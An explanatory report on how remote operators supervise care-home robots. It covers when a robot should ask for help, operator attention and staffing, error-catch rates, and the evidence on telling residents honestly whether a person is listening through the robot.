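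The participants were healthy and averaged 26 years old, so the software's assumption about gaze may suit them better than residents. Someone with dementia might stare at the robot because it frightens her, and the software would bring it closer. A blind resident who wants company might never look at it. The home should let the operator switch off this feature for particular residents, or at least test how firmly a command overrides it.

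### How NEO and Tau divide the work

Companies that sell household humanoids also combine operators with software, but they divide the work differently. When the Silicon Valley company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO, the robot could do only the most basic tasks by itself, such as opening a door. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggested that any task longer than about 30 seconds was probably too much for it. For other chores, customers could book a session in which a 1X employee in California operated the robot, and they could end the session at any time.

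Customers of 1X's NEO decided when an operator took over. This is reasonable for laundry but poorly suited to sensitive care, because a resident cannot know in advance when she will become confused about her tablets. 1X presented remote operation as temporary and planned to use data from early customers to make NEO fully autonomous.

The technicians who supervise Tau Robotics' cleaning robots wear virtual-reality goggles. Alexander Koch, the company's chief executive, told CBS News that humans mostly decide where the robot should vacuum. The technicians also step in when it gets stuck and watch for people coming too close. A home considering a similar service should ask whether the robot signals that it is stuck or a technician has to notice.

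Koch expected to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. A care home that buys a supervised service should make sure the supplier cannot withdraw supervision just because the software has become good enough at chores such as vacuuming.

### When the robot should ask for help

Asking an operator about everything would turn help requests into approval of every action, with all its delays. If the robot never asked, it would simply be autonomous. A rule for choosing between these extremes compares the expected loss from going ahead with the expected loss from waiting for an operator. The robot should ask when

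p_r × L > p_h × L + d

Here p_r is the probability that the robot makes an error, p_h is the probability that the operator does, L is the loss from an error, and d is the loss from the delay. L and d must use the same unit, such as money or points on a scale that the home draws up.

Suppose the robot is wrong 2% of the time and the operator 0.5% of the time, and waiting costs 5 points. If the error is a double dose of medicine with a loss of 1,000, going ahead has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Asking has an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,000 + 5 = 10, so the robot should ask. If the error would only make a resident miss the hairdresser, with a loss of 100, the figures are 2 for going ahead and 5.5 for asking, so it should not. All these numbers are invented, but rearranging the rule gives a useful threshold:

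L > d / (p_r − p_h) = 5 / 0.015 ≈ 333

The robot should ask the operator whenever an error would lose more than about 333 points. This threshold applies only if the operator is more reliable than the robot. If the robot is at least as reliable, asking can only add delay.

The harm from a delay depends heavily on when the robot asks for help. While a resident is still seated, a pause might mean a loss of 5 points. If she is halfway up, the loss might be 200, and under the rule the robot would go ahead even with a possible loss of 1,000 (20 against 205). It may still have been wrong to start without help, so designers should have it apply the rule before each step that it cannot safely pause, while waiting does little harm.

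The operator's error rate, p_h, can also change. If the robot asks too often, the operator may start skipping requests, as the supervisor in Senft's study skipped proposals, and p_h will rise. Giving each operator more robots has a similar effect, so the error rate depends partly on staffing.

A more serious weakness is that the robot has to estimate p_r itself. Suppose it is wrong 30% of the time because it misunderstands a resident's speech, but estimates its error rate at 0.1%. With a loss of 1,000, it calculates an expected loss of 1 for going ahead and 10 for asking the operator, so it goes ahead. The true expected loss is 300. The rule fails here because the fault that causes the errors also makes the robot underestimate them, so it never refers the case to the operator.

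Checking the average error rate does not solve this. Suppose the robot gives 1,000 replies and 20 are wrong, matching its estimate of 2%. If one resident with slurred speech received 50 of those replies and 15 of the errors, her error rate is 30%, while everyone else's is about 0.5%. If each error carries a loss of 100, a robot relying on the average would not ask the operator, though its expected loss from going ahead with her is 30. Even an operator who misunderstood her 10% of the time would reduce this to 15, including the delay. The home should therefore check the robot's estimates separately for residents and situations that are likely to be difficult for it.

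The robot can also be confidently wrong about L. If it mistakes an allegation against the night carer for another story about dancing, it will assign a small loss to a careless reply. Even an accurate estimate of how often it replies badly to dancing stories will not correct this error.

Some requests for an operator's help should therefore not depend on the robot's confidence. In the medicine example, a simple rule could alert an operator whenever a resident's answer disagrees with the medication record. The rule would miss a mishearing that happened to match the record, so an operator should also review a random sample of exchanges in which the robot did not ask for help. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of those exchanges contain a serious error, a review of 50 will find none about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a review of 300 will find none about 5% of the time. Residents also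 need a way to reach staff without relying on the robot to understand them, such as a direct call button.

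## Staffing remote supervision so that operators can intervene

A robot's help request or a resident's call button is useful only if someone can respond before harm occurs. Suppose a robot in the invented care home is about to help a resident out of her wheelchair, but its brakes are off. The remote operator has to notice the brakes, understand that the chair will roll back when the resident pushes on it, decide to stop the robot, and send the command while the resident is still seated. If the operator fails at any step, the resident may fall.

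The chance of a successful intervention is therefore a product, in which each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well:

P(intervention) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(decide correctly) × P(act in time)

If an operator must get four steps right to prevent an error, one who gets each step right 95% of the time prevents about 81% of errors. At 74% per step, the operator prevents only about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show how supervision can fail most of the time even though the operator usually gets each step right.

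### Why attention and skill fade

People are bad at supervising robots that rarely need help, which are the kind a care home would want. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

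Operators also lose skill when they rarely take control. Bainbridge pointed out that people who stop using a physical skill first lose the fine parts of it, such as timing and how strongly to respond. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect after taking over, then struggle to tell whether the machine or their own steering is at fault. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual is occurring, so they require more skill than routine operation.

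The first people to supervise care robots may have years of practice in caring for residents or driving robots, but their successors may have only watched screens. Bainbridge saw the same risk in automated plants, where the first supervisors had once run the plant by hand but later ones would not have that experience.

Operators also need to know what is happening when they take over. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A remote operator who answers a help request from a resident's room may have only a few seconds.

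One remedy is to automate less, so that the operator stays involved. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored levels of automation between manual and fully automatic control. Researchers had proposed these intermediate levels to improve situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on, and to reduce the poor performance of people who have been "out of the loop".

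The kind of involvement matters, though. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made every decision anyway and had to check the computer's as well. Asking an operator to approve every sentence a robot speaks could easily have the same effect. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. In the care home, operators could keep up their skills by driving the robot on low-risk errands and using a dummy to practise helping someone stand.

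Some failures, such as a resident's fall, happen too fast for remote operators to intervene, however many a provider hires. Bainbridge argued that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### What a restricted view does to judgement

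Even an alert operator may not understand what the robot's camera shows. In *Evaluating the Effects of Limited Perception on Interactive Decisions*, Valtazanos and Ramamoorthy tested this with 40 people and two NAO robots, the small humanoids from the autism studies. Each person drove one NAO while the other ran autonomously. They drove first with a full view of the arena, then with only the robot's camera feed (plus, in the harder task, a map of the robots' estimated positions).

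In the easier task, the autonomous robot walked towards one of two targets, and the driver had to work out which one and go to the other. The restricted view made little difference, with average speed falling from 87 to 77 millimetres a second and collisions from four to two in 100 trials. In the harder task, the driver's robot kept goal while the autonomous one tried to score. Drivers let in 71 of 150 shots with the full view and 90 with the restricted one. About two thirds of the 30 drivers did worse with the restricted view, and four did better. Many also spent more of the time giving no commands, apparently because they needed longer to make sense of what they saw.

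Every driver had the full view first, so practice may have made the restricted view seem less harmful than it was. According to the paper's abstract, drivers with a restricted view also did worse than an autonomous robot with the same limits, but the results do not include a score for an autonomous goalkeeper.

Steering around a parked trolley through a camera resembles the easier task. Judging whether a resident is about to sit back down is more like the harder one, because the operator must anticipate another person's next move, and she can be hard to predict even though she isn't trying to outwit the operator. Good performance on a simple driving course is weak evidence that operators can make such judgements, so the home should test operators on them using the robot's own cameras.

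### How many robots one operator can supervise

The simplest estimate of an operator's capacity needs two durations. Let U be the time a robot can safely work unattended, and A the time an operator must then spend on it. While one robot works by itself, the operator can attend to U/A others, so

robots per operator = U/A + 1

With nine minutes unattended and one minute of attention (invented figures), one operator could supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots.

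One operator can help ten robots that each need help 10% of the time without delay only if no two need it at once. If the robots need help independently, then when one needs it, the chance that at least one of the other nine does too is 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%. With three robots per operator, the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

A standard queueing calculation gives the waiting times that result from these clashes. If the unattended periods and the help times both vary randomly, following exponential distributions, a robot waits about two minutes for the operator when there are ten robots and about 13 seconds when there are three. Two minutes would be far too long for a resident who is halfway out of her chair.

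Real requests would not be independent. Most residents get up around the same time, and a network fault or a bad software update could make every robot need help at once. At those times, when residents most need the robots, waits would be longer than the calculation suggests.

A provider can also misjudge the two durations. A robot's behavior may become unacceptable long before it asks for help, so U may be shorter than the time between help requests. The duration A has to include the time an operator needs to find out what is happening. If including that time raises A from one minute to three, the estimate falls from ten robots to four.

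Giving each operator fewer robots brings back the problem of boredom. With the same figures, an operator who supervised only the home's two robots would have nothing to do for about 80% of the shift. It is better to share operators for most of the day and give each resident one operator's full attention during dangerous acts. If a robot helps with 20 stands a day, each lasting 30 seconds, and the operator joins two minutes early to look around and talk to the resident, the robot requires 50 minutes of an operator's full attention a day.

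Search-and-rescue teams, by contrast, commonly use two or more operators for each mobile robot, according to Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*. A supplier's ratio of operators to robots therefore means little unless the supplier also says what the robots were doing.

### How many errors supervision removes

If software makes errors in a fraction e of acts and operators catch a fraction c of them in time, the fraction of acts in which a resident experiences an error is

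e × (1 − c)

If a robot makes an error in 2% of its acts, residents would experience 20 errors per 1,000 acts without supervision. Operators who catch 80% of errors would reduce that to four, while operators who catch 30% would reduce it only to 14.

Operators can also cause errors by interrupting a robot that was acting correctly. If they override 1% of the acts that the software would have performed correctly, and each override causes an error, the total error rate rises to about 1.4% with the attentive operators and 2.4% with the inattentive ones. The inattentive operators then cause more errors than they prevent.

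Better software may also help less than a buyer expects. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but operators who now have little to catch become less attentive, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. Residents would then experience errors in 0.35% of acts instead of 0.4%, so almost all of the improvement would be lost. (How far attention would really fall is an open question that the provider should test.)

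A provider cannot calculate the catch rate from a record of interventions, because the record omits the errors that operators missed. Reviewers could look for missed errors in a sample of past sessions, or the provider could stage errors and count how many the operators catch. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a working system if its failure rate were artificially raised, so it is better to stage errors in a simulator. If operators catch 40 of 50 staged errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. Operators who know they are being tested will also probably do better than usual.

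| What a provider should measure | What an average could hide |
|---|---|
| How long a robot can safely work unattended | Acts for which the answer is zero, such as helping someone stand |
| Time from a help request to the operator's first useful action | The longest waits, especially in the morning |
| How many robots need help at once | Clusters after an outage or update |
| Share of errors that operators catch in time | Missed errors that are rare but serious, and lapses late in a shift |
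| Share of correct acts that operators wrongly override | Operators who interrupt constantly or never |

### When a second operator helps

A second operator might catch some of the errors that one operator would miss in a difficult decision. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple way to combine two people's judgements. They recruited 100 people online and analysed results from 80. In each of 100 trials, a participant steered two simulated robots towards a narrow gap for six seconds each. One robot responded after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. The participant chose the robot that seemed more responsive and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

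The researchers then paired the participants by computer. When two partners had disagreed about the same pair of delays, the researchers took the more confident answer. On average, this was more accurate than the better partner's answers alone. But it was less accurate when the partners' success rates differed by more than eight percentage points, or when neither partner's confidence was a good guide to whether they were right.

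The partners never met, so the experiment left out the time people take to confer and the tendency to defer to a senior colleague. It also treated both mistakes as equally bad. In the care home, if one operator is certain that a resident is ready to stand and another has slight doubts, following the more confident one could lead to a broken hip, while waiting would delay the resident by a few minutes. For acts like this, either operator should be able to stop the robot, however confident the other is.

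Conversation is harder to share. In *Crowd of Oz* (Abbas, Khan and colleagues, 2020), groups of untrained online workers spoke through Pepper, the talking robot from the Swiss interviews, to an actress playing a stressed student. The workers could see and hear her, and Pepper spoke whichever reply arrived first. Each group size had five sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average. Two clinical psychologists rated the transcripts for professionalism.

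| Workers at once | Average delay before a reply | Breaks in continuity, all five sessions | Average cost of a session | Psychologists' average rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.82 seconds | 11 | $4.93 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 6.79 seconds | 15 | $6.60 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 6.79 seconds | 28 | $8.59 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 4.12 seconds | 36 | $18.00 | 3.4 |

Eight workers replied significantly faster than one, presumably because the fastest of eight typists is usually faster than a single typist. The extra workers, at a cost of roughly $96 an hour, did not significantly improve the quality ratings. Breaks in continuity included sudden changes of subject, Pepper reading out workers' complaints about the sound, and new workers saying "hello" in the middle of the conversation. Workers in the waiting queue could read the chat, but some still made the actress explain her problems again.

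One worker had Pepper ask a student, "who cares about your studies?" Another quickly steered the conversation back to the student's difficulties, so having more people helped the conversation recover, but the student had already heard the remark. With a real resident in distress, it would be safer to keep one operator on the conversation while a second follows it silently, ready to take over.

### Training, and knowing the resident

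An operator can be skilled at controlling a robot and still not know what a particular person needs. A trial in a Paris hospital shows how much preparation both can take. *Affective and Engagement Issues in the Conception and Assessment* (Rouaix, Retru-Chavastel and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial, which offered nine patients with dementia (average age 86) one therapy session with a therapist alone and three in which the robot NAO assisted her. An engineer at the back of the room controlled what the robot said and did.

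The patients rated the sessions with NAO higher (4.3 out of 5, versus 3.6) and showed pleasure for more of the time (13%, versus 9%). They participated actively for slightly less of the time, but that difference was not significant. Because the therapist led every session, using the robot added a second professional to each patient's care rather than saving labour.

The engineer worked from screens of prepared phrases and movements for each stage of the session, with extra buttons for quick reactions such as "Take your time". Rouaix and colleagues report that this required sustained attention, a special sensitivity and knowledge of where every button was. The engineer had built the software, which made the job easier. The researchers expected anyone else to need extensive training, even though they had designed the controls to be intuitive.

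Before the sessions, the researchers used a questionnaire to learn about each patient's life and interests. One patient liked cooking, so NAO asked him for the ingredients of pancakes. An operator who supervises robots in several homes would need similar notes on screen, short enough to read during a takeover. Local staff would also have to brief operators at the start of each shift on recent events, such as a death in the family.

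Training should cover more than the controls and a script. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. She recommended teaching general strategies by having trainees practise on rare problems that the trainer knows about and they do not. In the care home, trainees could practise with an actor who turns a chat about dancing into an allegation of abuse. The exercise should continue until the trainee has reached the right person in the building, because a kind response doesn't protect anyone if the operator doesn't know whom to call. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automation may require the most training, because operators get so little practice on the job.

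The psychologists who rated the Pepper conversations made suggestions that would suit many operators. They advised workers to let the person describe her worries without interruption, ask what she had already tried, and avoid advice too general to use. They also objected to personal questions about her age and whether she had a partner. Operators do not need a clinical qualification to follow these suggestions, but a provider would have to train them and check that they do so.

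The home should test separately whether operators understand its own residents, since a general language certificate does not establish this. An operator may speak a language fluently but fail to understand a resident who has a strong dialect or slurred speech after a stroke. Some people with dementia also go back to a language they spoke as children.

### Shifts, distress and distance

The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. A lapse of attention in this work might spoil a recording but would not injure a resident. A home should still ask whether its operators also do this kind of work, because someone who has spent the morning repeating one task may not be alert enough to supervise a robot that is helping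 people stand.

There is little evidence for any particular safe shift length. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to watching when very little happens, and operators who are actively driving may last longer. Valtazanos and Ramamoorthy found no clear sign of fatigue, nor did a remote-grasping study they cite, which lasted up to ten minutes, but such short tests can't show how operators perform in the seventh hour of a shift. A provider could start by rotating operators between watching, driving and other work every half hour, then adjust the schedule using their catch rates at different times of day.

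Operators may also hear things that upset them, such as a resident saying that she wants to die. A resident who thinks she is talking to a machine may insult it or make sexual remarks, which the operator will hear. Seeing someone fall could be particularly distressing for an operator hundreds of kilometres away, who can do little except call for help. Operators therefore need permission to hand over a conversation, a supervisor they can reach immediately, and paid time to recover afterwards.

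Abbas and colleagues let workers leave at any time and still be paid, partly in case the conversation upset them. Of the 245 people they recruited, only 102 stayed until the end of a session. Their system kept spare workers waiting, and in one-worker sessions it took less than a tenth of a second on average to replace someone who left. Larger groups took between 29 and 55 seconds on average to return to full size. A care home would need to let operators leave and have a replacement who knows what the resident has just said, so it would have to pay standby staff even on quiet days.

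The way a provider pays operators can also affect how they treat residents. Abbas and colleagues paid workers at least the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour while they waited, two cents for each reply, and three cents more if Pepper used it. Since Pepper used the first reply it received, the bonus rewarded speed. Paying operators for each help request they close would give them a similar reason to hurry a confused resident. Hourly pay avoids this, as long as managers don't set targets that have the same effect.

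Hiring operators abroad could reduce costs, and operators in a distant time zone can cover the residents' night during their own daytime. But they may lack basic local knowledge. One worker had Pepper announce that it was time for breakfast when it was one in the afternoon where the actress was. In a session with workers in India, Pepper recommended prayer and told her that God was always with her. Some residents would welcome this, but the psychologists advised waiting for the person to raise religion first. Workers in any country could make either mistake, and a screen showing the local time and the resident's wishes about religion would prevent most such mistakes.

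Longer connections add delay as well. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 0.1 seconds to reach an operator 10,000 kilometres away and return, before any delay from equipment. This hardly matters in a conversation, but it leaves an operator less time to stop a movement. An overseas operator also cannot walk into the room, and may be harder to hold legally responsible for a mistake. The home therefore needs a carer on site who can reach the resident quickly, and the operator needs a direct line to that carer that still works if the robot's connection fails.

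## Telling people who controls the robot

A resident may not know that her robot has an operator, let alone one 10,000 kilometres away. She will still believe something about who is answering her, and that belief can change how she responds even if it is wrong. She may think that an operated robot is autonomous, or that an autonomous one has an operator.

| | She believes a person is in control | She believes software is in control |
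|---|---|---|
| **A person is in control** | Open remote operation | Hidden operator: she may say things she would not want a person to hear |
| **Software is in control** | Imagined operator: she may ask for help that nobody hears | Open autonomy |

Believing that a person is operating an autonomous robot can also be dangerous. A resident who thinks a nurse is listening might mention a pain in her chest to the robot and then wait, instead of pressing her call button.

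In studies of the android ERICA, people laughed and murmured more when an operator controlled it than when it ran autonomously, although they believed it was autonomous in both cases. This suggests that who actually controls a robot affects how people behave, apart from what they believe about it. To measure the effect of belief, researchers keep the robot the same and tell people different things about who controls it.

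### One robot, two explanations

For *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (2025), Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues invited 33 people aged 19 to 40 to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. There the robot Pepper asked each of them to show an identity document, help feed a friend's cat, play Sudoku and dance. An operator triggered Pepper's behaviour every time, but the researchers told 16 people that Pepper was acting independently and 17 that a person was controlling it.

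Participants who believed Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere than those who thought a person was controlling it, at 6.36 against 5.16 out of 7. The two groups did not differ significantly in their behaviour or in how capable, reliable and ethical they rated the robot. For example, 13 of the 16 who believed it was autonomous showed Pepper their identity document, compared with 12 of the 17 in the other group. The researchers had misdescribed the robot to the group that rated it as more sincere, so a home cannot take a high sincerity rating as a sign that it has been honest with people.

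The result may also be a fluke. The researchers compared the two groups on 12 measures (four kinds of trust, three social impressions and five behaviours) and report no correction for making so many comparisons. If belief made no difference to anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the four trust ratings alone, that gives 0.0125, which the sincerity result (p = 0.0376) does not meet. However, 33 people are too few to rule out real differences in behaviour. In the group that believed Pepper was autonomous, 81% filled the cat's bowl, compared with 65% of the other group. A gap of that size would matter to a care home if a larger study confirmed it.

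The two groups also differed in more than the explanation they were given. People in the remote-control group saw the observation room, and a controller came in before each of the five tasks to adjust Pepper and announce that it was ready. These interruptions could make any robot seem less sincere. That group was also more conscientious on average, and Fallahi and colleagues do not report checking whether people believed what they were told. The study is therefore weak support for hiding an operator.

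People's beliefs about who controls a robot may have a larger effect on how they talk to it. Bennett, Williams and colleagues, in *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, asked 33 people aged 18 to 25 to teach a robot and a human, one after the other, how to rearrange boxes and towers in a room. A person wearing an exoskeleton and a virtual-reality headset always controlled the robot. People who thought it was autonomous used 73 words on average to instruct it, while those who knew about the operator used 205. Both groups used about 90 to 100 words with the human, so those who knew about the operator gave unusually long instructions only to the robot. Their word counts varied widely, and a few very talkative people may account for much of the difference.

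The share of requests that people phrased politely, as in "Can you move the box?", did not differ significantly. People also thought the robot understood less than the human in the room did, even if they knew a human was operating it. One participant told the supposed operator to "go forward point-two-five seconds", as if programming a machine. A resident who knows about the operator might similarly expect too little of the operator and leave out something a person would have understood.

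### What openness costs

A home might worry that mentioning an operator will make the robot less likeable. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, a Toyota-led study, Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2020) had a household robot fetch a pen for 36 people. Each person did the errand in three versions, typing messages as the robot worked. They exchanged messages only with a human helper in the remote version, only with the robot in the autonomous version, and with both in the combined version, where the robot openly asked the helper to pick out the right pen.

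| | Remote | Autonomous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness, rated straight after (out of 5) | 3.17 | 3.97 | 3.83 |
| Affinity for the robot, average rank afterwards (1 is best) | 2.44 | 1.47 | 2.08 |
| Sense of security, average rank afterwards (1 is best) | 1.75 | 2.47 | 1.83 |

People felt the most affinity for the autonomous robot and the least for the remotely operated one, with the combined version in between. They felt most secure with the remote version and least secure with the autonomous one. The combined version did well on both measures. Its friendliness rating was not significantly lower than the autonomous robot's, and people ranked it about as high for security as the remote version.

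The robot moved in almost the same way in all three versions. In each, software drove the robot and planned its grip, and an operator marked the pen on a screen. The helper in the remote version only pretended to drive, and the operator in the autonomous version stayed hidden, so people were told accurately who controlled the robot only in the combined version.

These results may not apply to the care home. The robot was not humanlike, nobody spoke aloud, and 33 of the 36 participants were engineering students. In the remote version the robot took no part in the conversation, which could by itself explain why people felt less affinity for it. The finding about security is also uncertain, because people rated themselves slightly more relaxed straight after the autonomous version than after the remote one. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that some participants may have reconsidered the operator's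 contribution after the experiment.

A little evidence bears on telling people who controls a humanlike robot. *Autonomous vs. tele-operated* (Weiss, Wurhofer and colleagues, 2008) reports on two focus groups about videos of people working with the humanoid HRP-2. Participants were positive about the remotely controlled robot and generally open to a humanoid partner as long as the division between human and robot work stayed clear.

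### An operator who seems to stay

Telling someone once that control has changed may not change how the robot feels to them. Tanaka and colleagues tested this with 16 undergraduates in *Physical embodiment can produce robot operator’s pseudo presence*. Eight of them first talked to the Telenoid, an android with a deliberately neutral face, and all eight believed that a member of the research team was listening through it. Nobody was listening. Software made the android nod and murmur whenever the speaker paused for 0.6 seconds after talking for more than two seconds.

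The researchers then told them, truthfully, that the android was autonomous, and they talked to it again. Compared with the eight people who had only the autonomous conversation, they felt more strongly that their earlier partner was listening in the same room. When the voice came from a loudspeaker without a robot, the earlier experience made no significant difference. The robot's body therefore seems to help the impression last, though the evidence is thin, with only eight people in each group and a single question.

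Tanaka and colleagues present this as a possible benefit. A caregiver could talk to a lonely person through a robot and then leave, and the person might still feel the caregiver's presence. But the same feeling could make the person rely on a caregiver who has gone. If the person tells the robot they feel faint and it nods, they may think the caregiver knows.

People can also overlook an operator who is there. *Telenoid android robot as an embodied perceptual social regulation medium* (Sorbello, Chella and colleagues, 2014) reports that 142 students in Palermo who met the remotely operated Telenoid tended to perceive it as an autonomous partner. In an experiment by Yamaoka and others, cited by Yamamoto and colleagues, people who knew about the operator beforehand still tended to feel that they were dealing with the robot itself. A resident may understand that a nurse is listening and, fifteen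 minutes later, confide in the robot as if no one were.

### Confiding in a machine

Whether someone is listening matters most when a resident has something embarrassing or frightening to say. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested how people's beliefs about who was listening affected such conversations. Participants talked to a virtual interviewer, an on-screen character that asked about their sleep, other symptoms and proudest achievements. Software controlled the character in some interviews, and in others a human operator chose what it said and when. The researchers separately varied what they told participants, so some believed they were talking to a computer when a person was listening, and others believed a person was listening when no one was.

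People who believed that the interviewer was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal matters than those who believed a person controlled it (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or software was actually in control had no significant effect on either score. It affected only how usable people found the system, and they found it more usable with a human operator. One participant who had heard about the listeners said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

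The effect was probably modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. The researchers also excluded everyone who answered wrongly when asked at the end who was in control. Removing people after random assignment can leave groups that differ for other reasons.

Gratch and colleagues measured how people felt about disclosing but had no objective measure of how much they disclosed. USC Today's account of the team's journal article made the stronger claim that people were more honest about their symptoms if they believed no human was observing.

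PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an online experiment that points the opposite way. In it, 22 adults talked to two chatbots and disclosed more to the one that the researchers had introduced as human. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, said that people in his earlier work had also tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. Both patterns could be real, because a person may fear a stranger's judgement when asked about symptoms but want a human listener when the subject is less shameful and sympathy matters more.

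None of these experiments shows what happens with a humanlike robot that someone meets every day. The one in which Pepper asked for an identity document comes closest. It found no clear difference, but showing a document is much less personal than admitting to despair. The effect could also change with time. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which people who used a virtual human repeatedly described themselves in increasingly flattering ways, while those who used a text system gave less flattering accounts.

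If the effect does hold for robots, a home that hid its operator might learn about pain, drinking or bullying that residents would otherwise keep to themselves, and some of them would get help sooner. But residents would be sharing these things because they falsely believed that nobody was listening. Hiding the operator would be useful only if it changed what residents said, and a large change would indicate that many of them did not want a person to hear and would object.

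In the interviewer experiment, people's fear depended on who they believed was in control, not on who actually was. Software running without an operator should therefore put residents at ease just as well, and the home would not have to lie. It could offer each resident a choice between talking to software alone and talking to a person through the robot. The first option is honest only if nobody monitors the conversation. If the software will alert staff when it detects an allegation of abuse, the resident needs to know that before she starts. The warning may discourage some disclosures, but it lets her decide for herself what to risk.

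### Temporary concealment in research

Researchers have a better argument for hiding operators than care homes do. Gratch and colleagues could hardly have separated the effect of who participants believed was in control from the effect of who actually was without telling some of them something untrue. Their participants were adults who had agreed to take part, and the researchers debriefed them at the end. Fallahi and colleagues had ethics committee approval and also fully debriefed everyone. The false belief lasted only for a session, and the findings could help researchers design robots that people can be honest with.

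Debriefing people after a session cannot undo what they disclosed during it. Someone who described their symptoms to a supposedly automated interviewer while an operator listened has already told a stranger, and learning this later may feel like a further harm. Agreeing to talk to a computer is also different from agreeing to let a person listen. People who discover the deception have reason to doubt later explanations, even true ones, which matters more if they will meet the same robot again.

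These objections are stronger for children and for people with dementia. In the early DREAM experiments, a hidden person controlled the NAO robot during sessions with children as young as three. A parent can agree to this on a child's behalf, and copying a robot's gestures reveals little that is private. But if a child told the robot a secret, the child might not understand an explanation afterwards, or might be upset by it. A resident with dementia may forget the debriefing within minutes and keep the false belief it was meant to correct.

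Researchers can sometimes conceal who controls the robot without lying. They could tell participants that a person will operate it in some sessions and software in others, and that they will learn which at the end. Participants would then decide what to say knowing that someone might be listening. This approach would suit many comparisons of operators with software, but not every research question, because a participant who is unsure who is in control differs from one who is convinced. Participants could still have the right to delete their recordings after the debriefing.

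A care service has no final session after which it can explain everything. Laban told PsyPost that his team did not advocate deceiving users or pretending that chatbots are human. According to the article, even subtle deception can harm trust and may be inappropriate with vulnerable people.

### What to tell residents, and when

The explanation should begin before a resident first uses the robot, in an unhurried conversation with a staff member she knows. A paragraph in the admission papers is not enough. She needs to know who may operate the robot, when that person can see or hear her, and how to refuse. Telling her that "a person may assist" is too vague, because she may feel differently about a nurse, her daughter and a contractor abroad. The home could also let her meet the operator on a video call or see the controls.

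Even a clear explanation often fails. Gratch and colleagues used diagrams as well as a spoken description to tell people who controlled the interviewer, but judging by how many people they excluded, at least 64 of 239 still gave the wrong answer at the end. Some of them may have been given a false account and seen through it, which would not happen with a true one. The home should still check by asking the resident a question such as "If you told the robot a secret now, could anybody hear it?" If the resident gets it wrong, the explanation needs to change.

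The next explanation comes when control changes. In the invented care home, a nurse called Maria operates the robot when the software needs help, so the explanation might be worded as follows.

| Moment | What the resident hears |
|---|---|
| Start of a visit | "A computer is talking to you. Nobody else can hear us at the moment." |
| Before a takeover | "I'm not sure about your tablets. Can I ask Maria, the nurse, to help? She'll be able to see and hear you." |
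| Maria joins | "Hello, it's Maria. I'm speaking to you through the robot." |
| Maria leaves | "I'm going now and I won't be able to hear you. If you need somebody, press your call button." |

The robot has to make the announcement before Maria starts listening, even if she doesn't plan to speak. If she hears the whole visit or approves each reply, the opening line would be false. The robot could instead say, "A computer suggests my words and Maria checks them. She can hear us both." If the resident refuses to let Maria join, the software should leave the tablets alone and call a carer to the room.

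The wording used when Maria leaves matters as much as the wording used when she arrives, because the students felt their absent partner's presence for so long. Different voices would also help residents notice the change. ERICA's operators imitated its synthetic voice to keep the experiment fair, but in a care home Maria should speak in her own voice, and the software should use one that nobody could mistake for hers.

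Frequent announcements can become a nuisance. If control changed 15 times in a ten-minute visit and each announcement took eight seconds (invented figures), the announcements would take up two minutes. It would then be better to say at the start that Maria will be present throughout, and to have her stay. The robot should tell a resident about the operator while she is still seated, rather than when she is halfway out of her chair. If an emergency requires an unplanned takeover, the operator should help first and explain afterwards.

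Some residents will understand an explanation and then forget it. Staff can find out how long a resident remembers it by repeating the question about the secret after five or ten minutes. For a resident who forgets quickly, a cue that stays in view is better than a sentence she has to remember. The robot could show Maria's live face on a screen while Maria is listening, much as the robot that visited elderly people at home showed their caregiver's face. A coloured light would be a poor substitute, because the resident would have to remember what the colour meant. If the resident asks "Is somebody there?", she should get a short, true answer every time. The home should test the software on this question, including indirect versions such as "Are you a real girl?"

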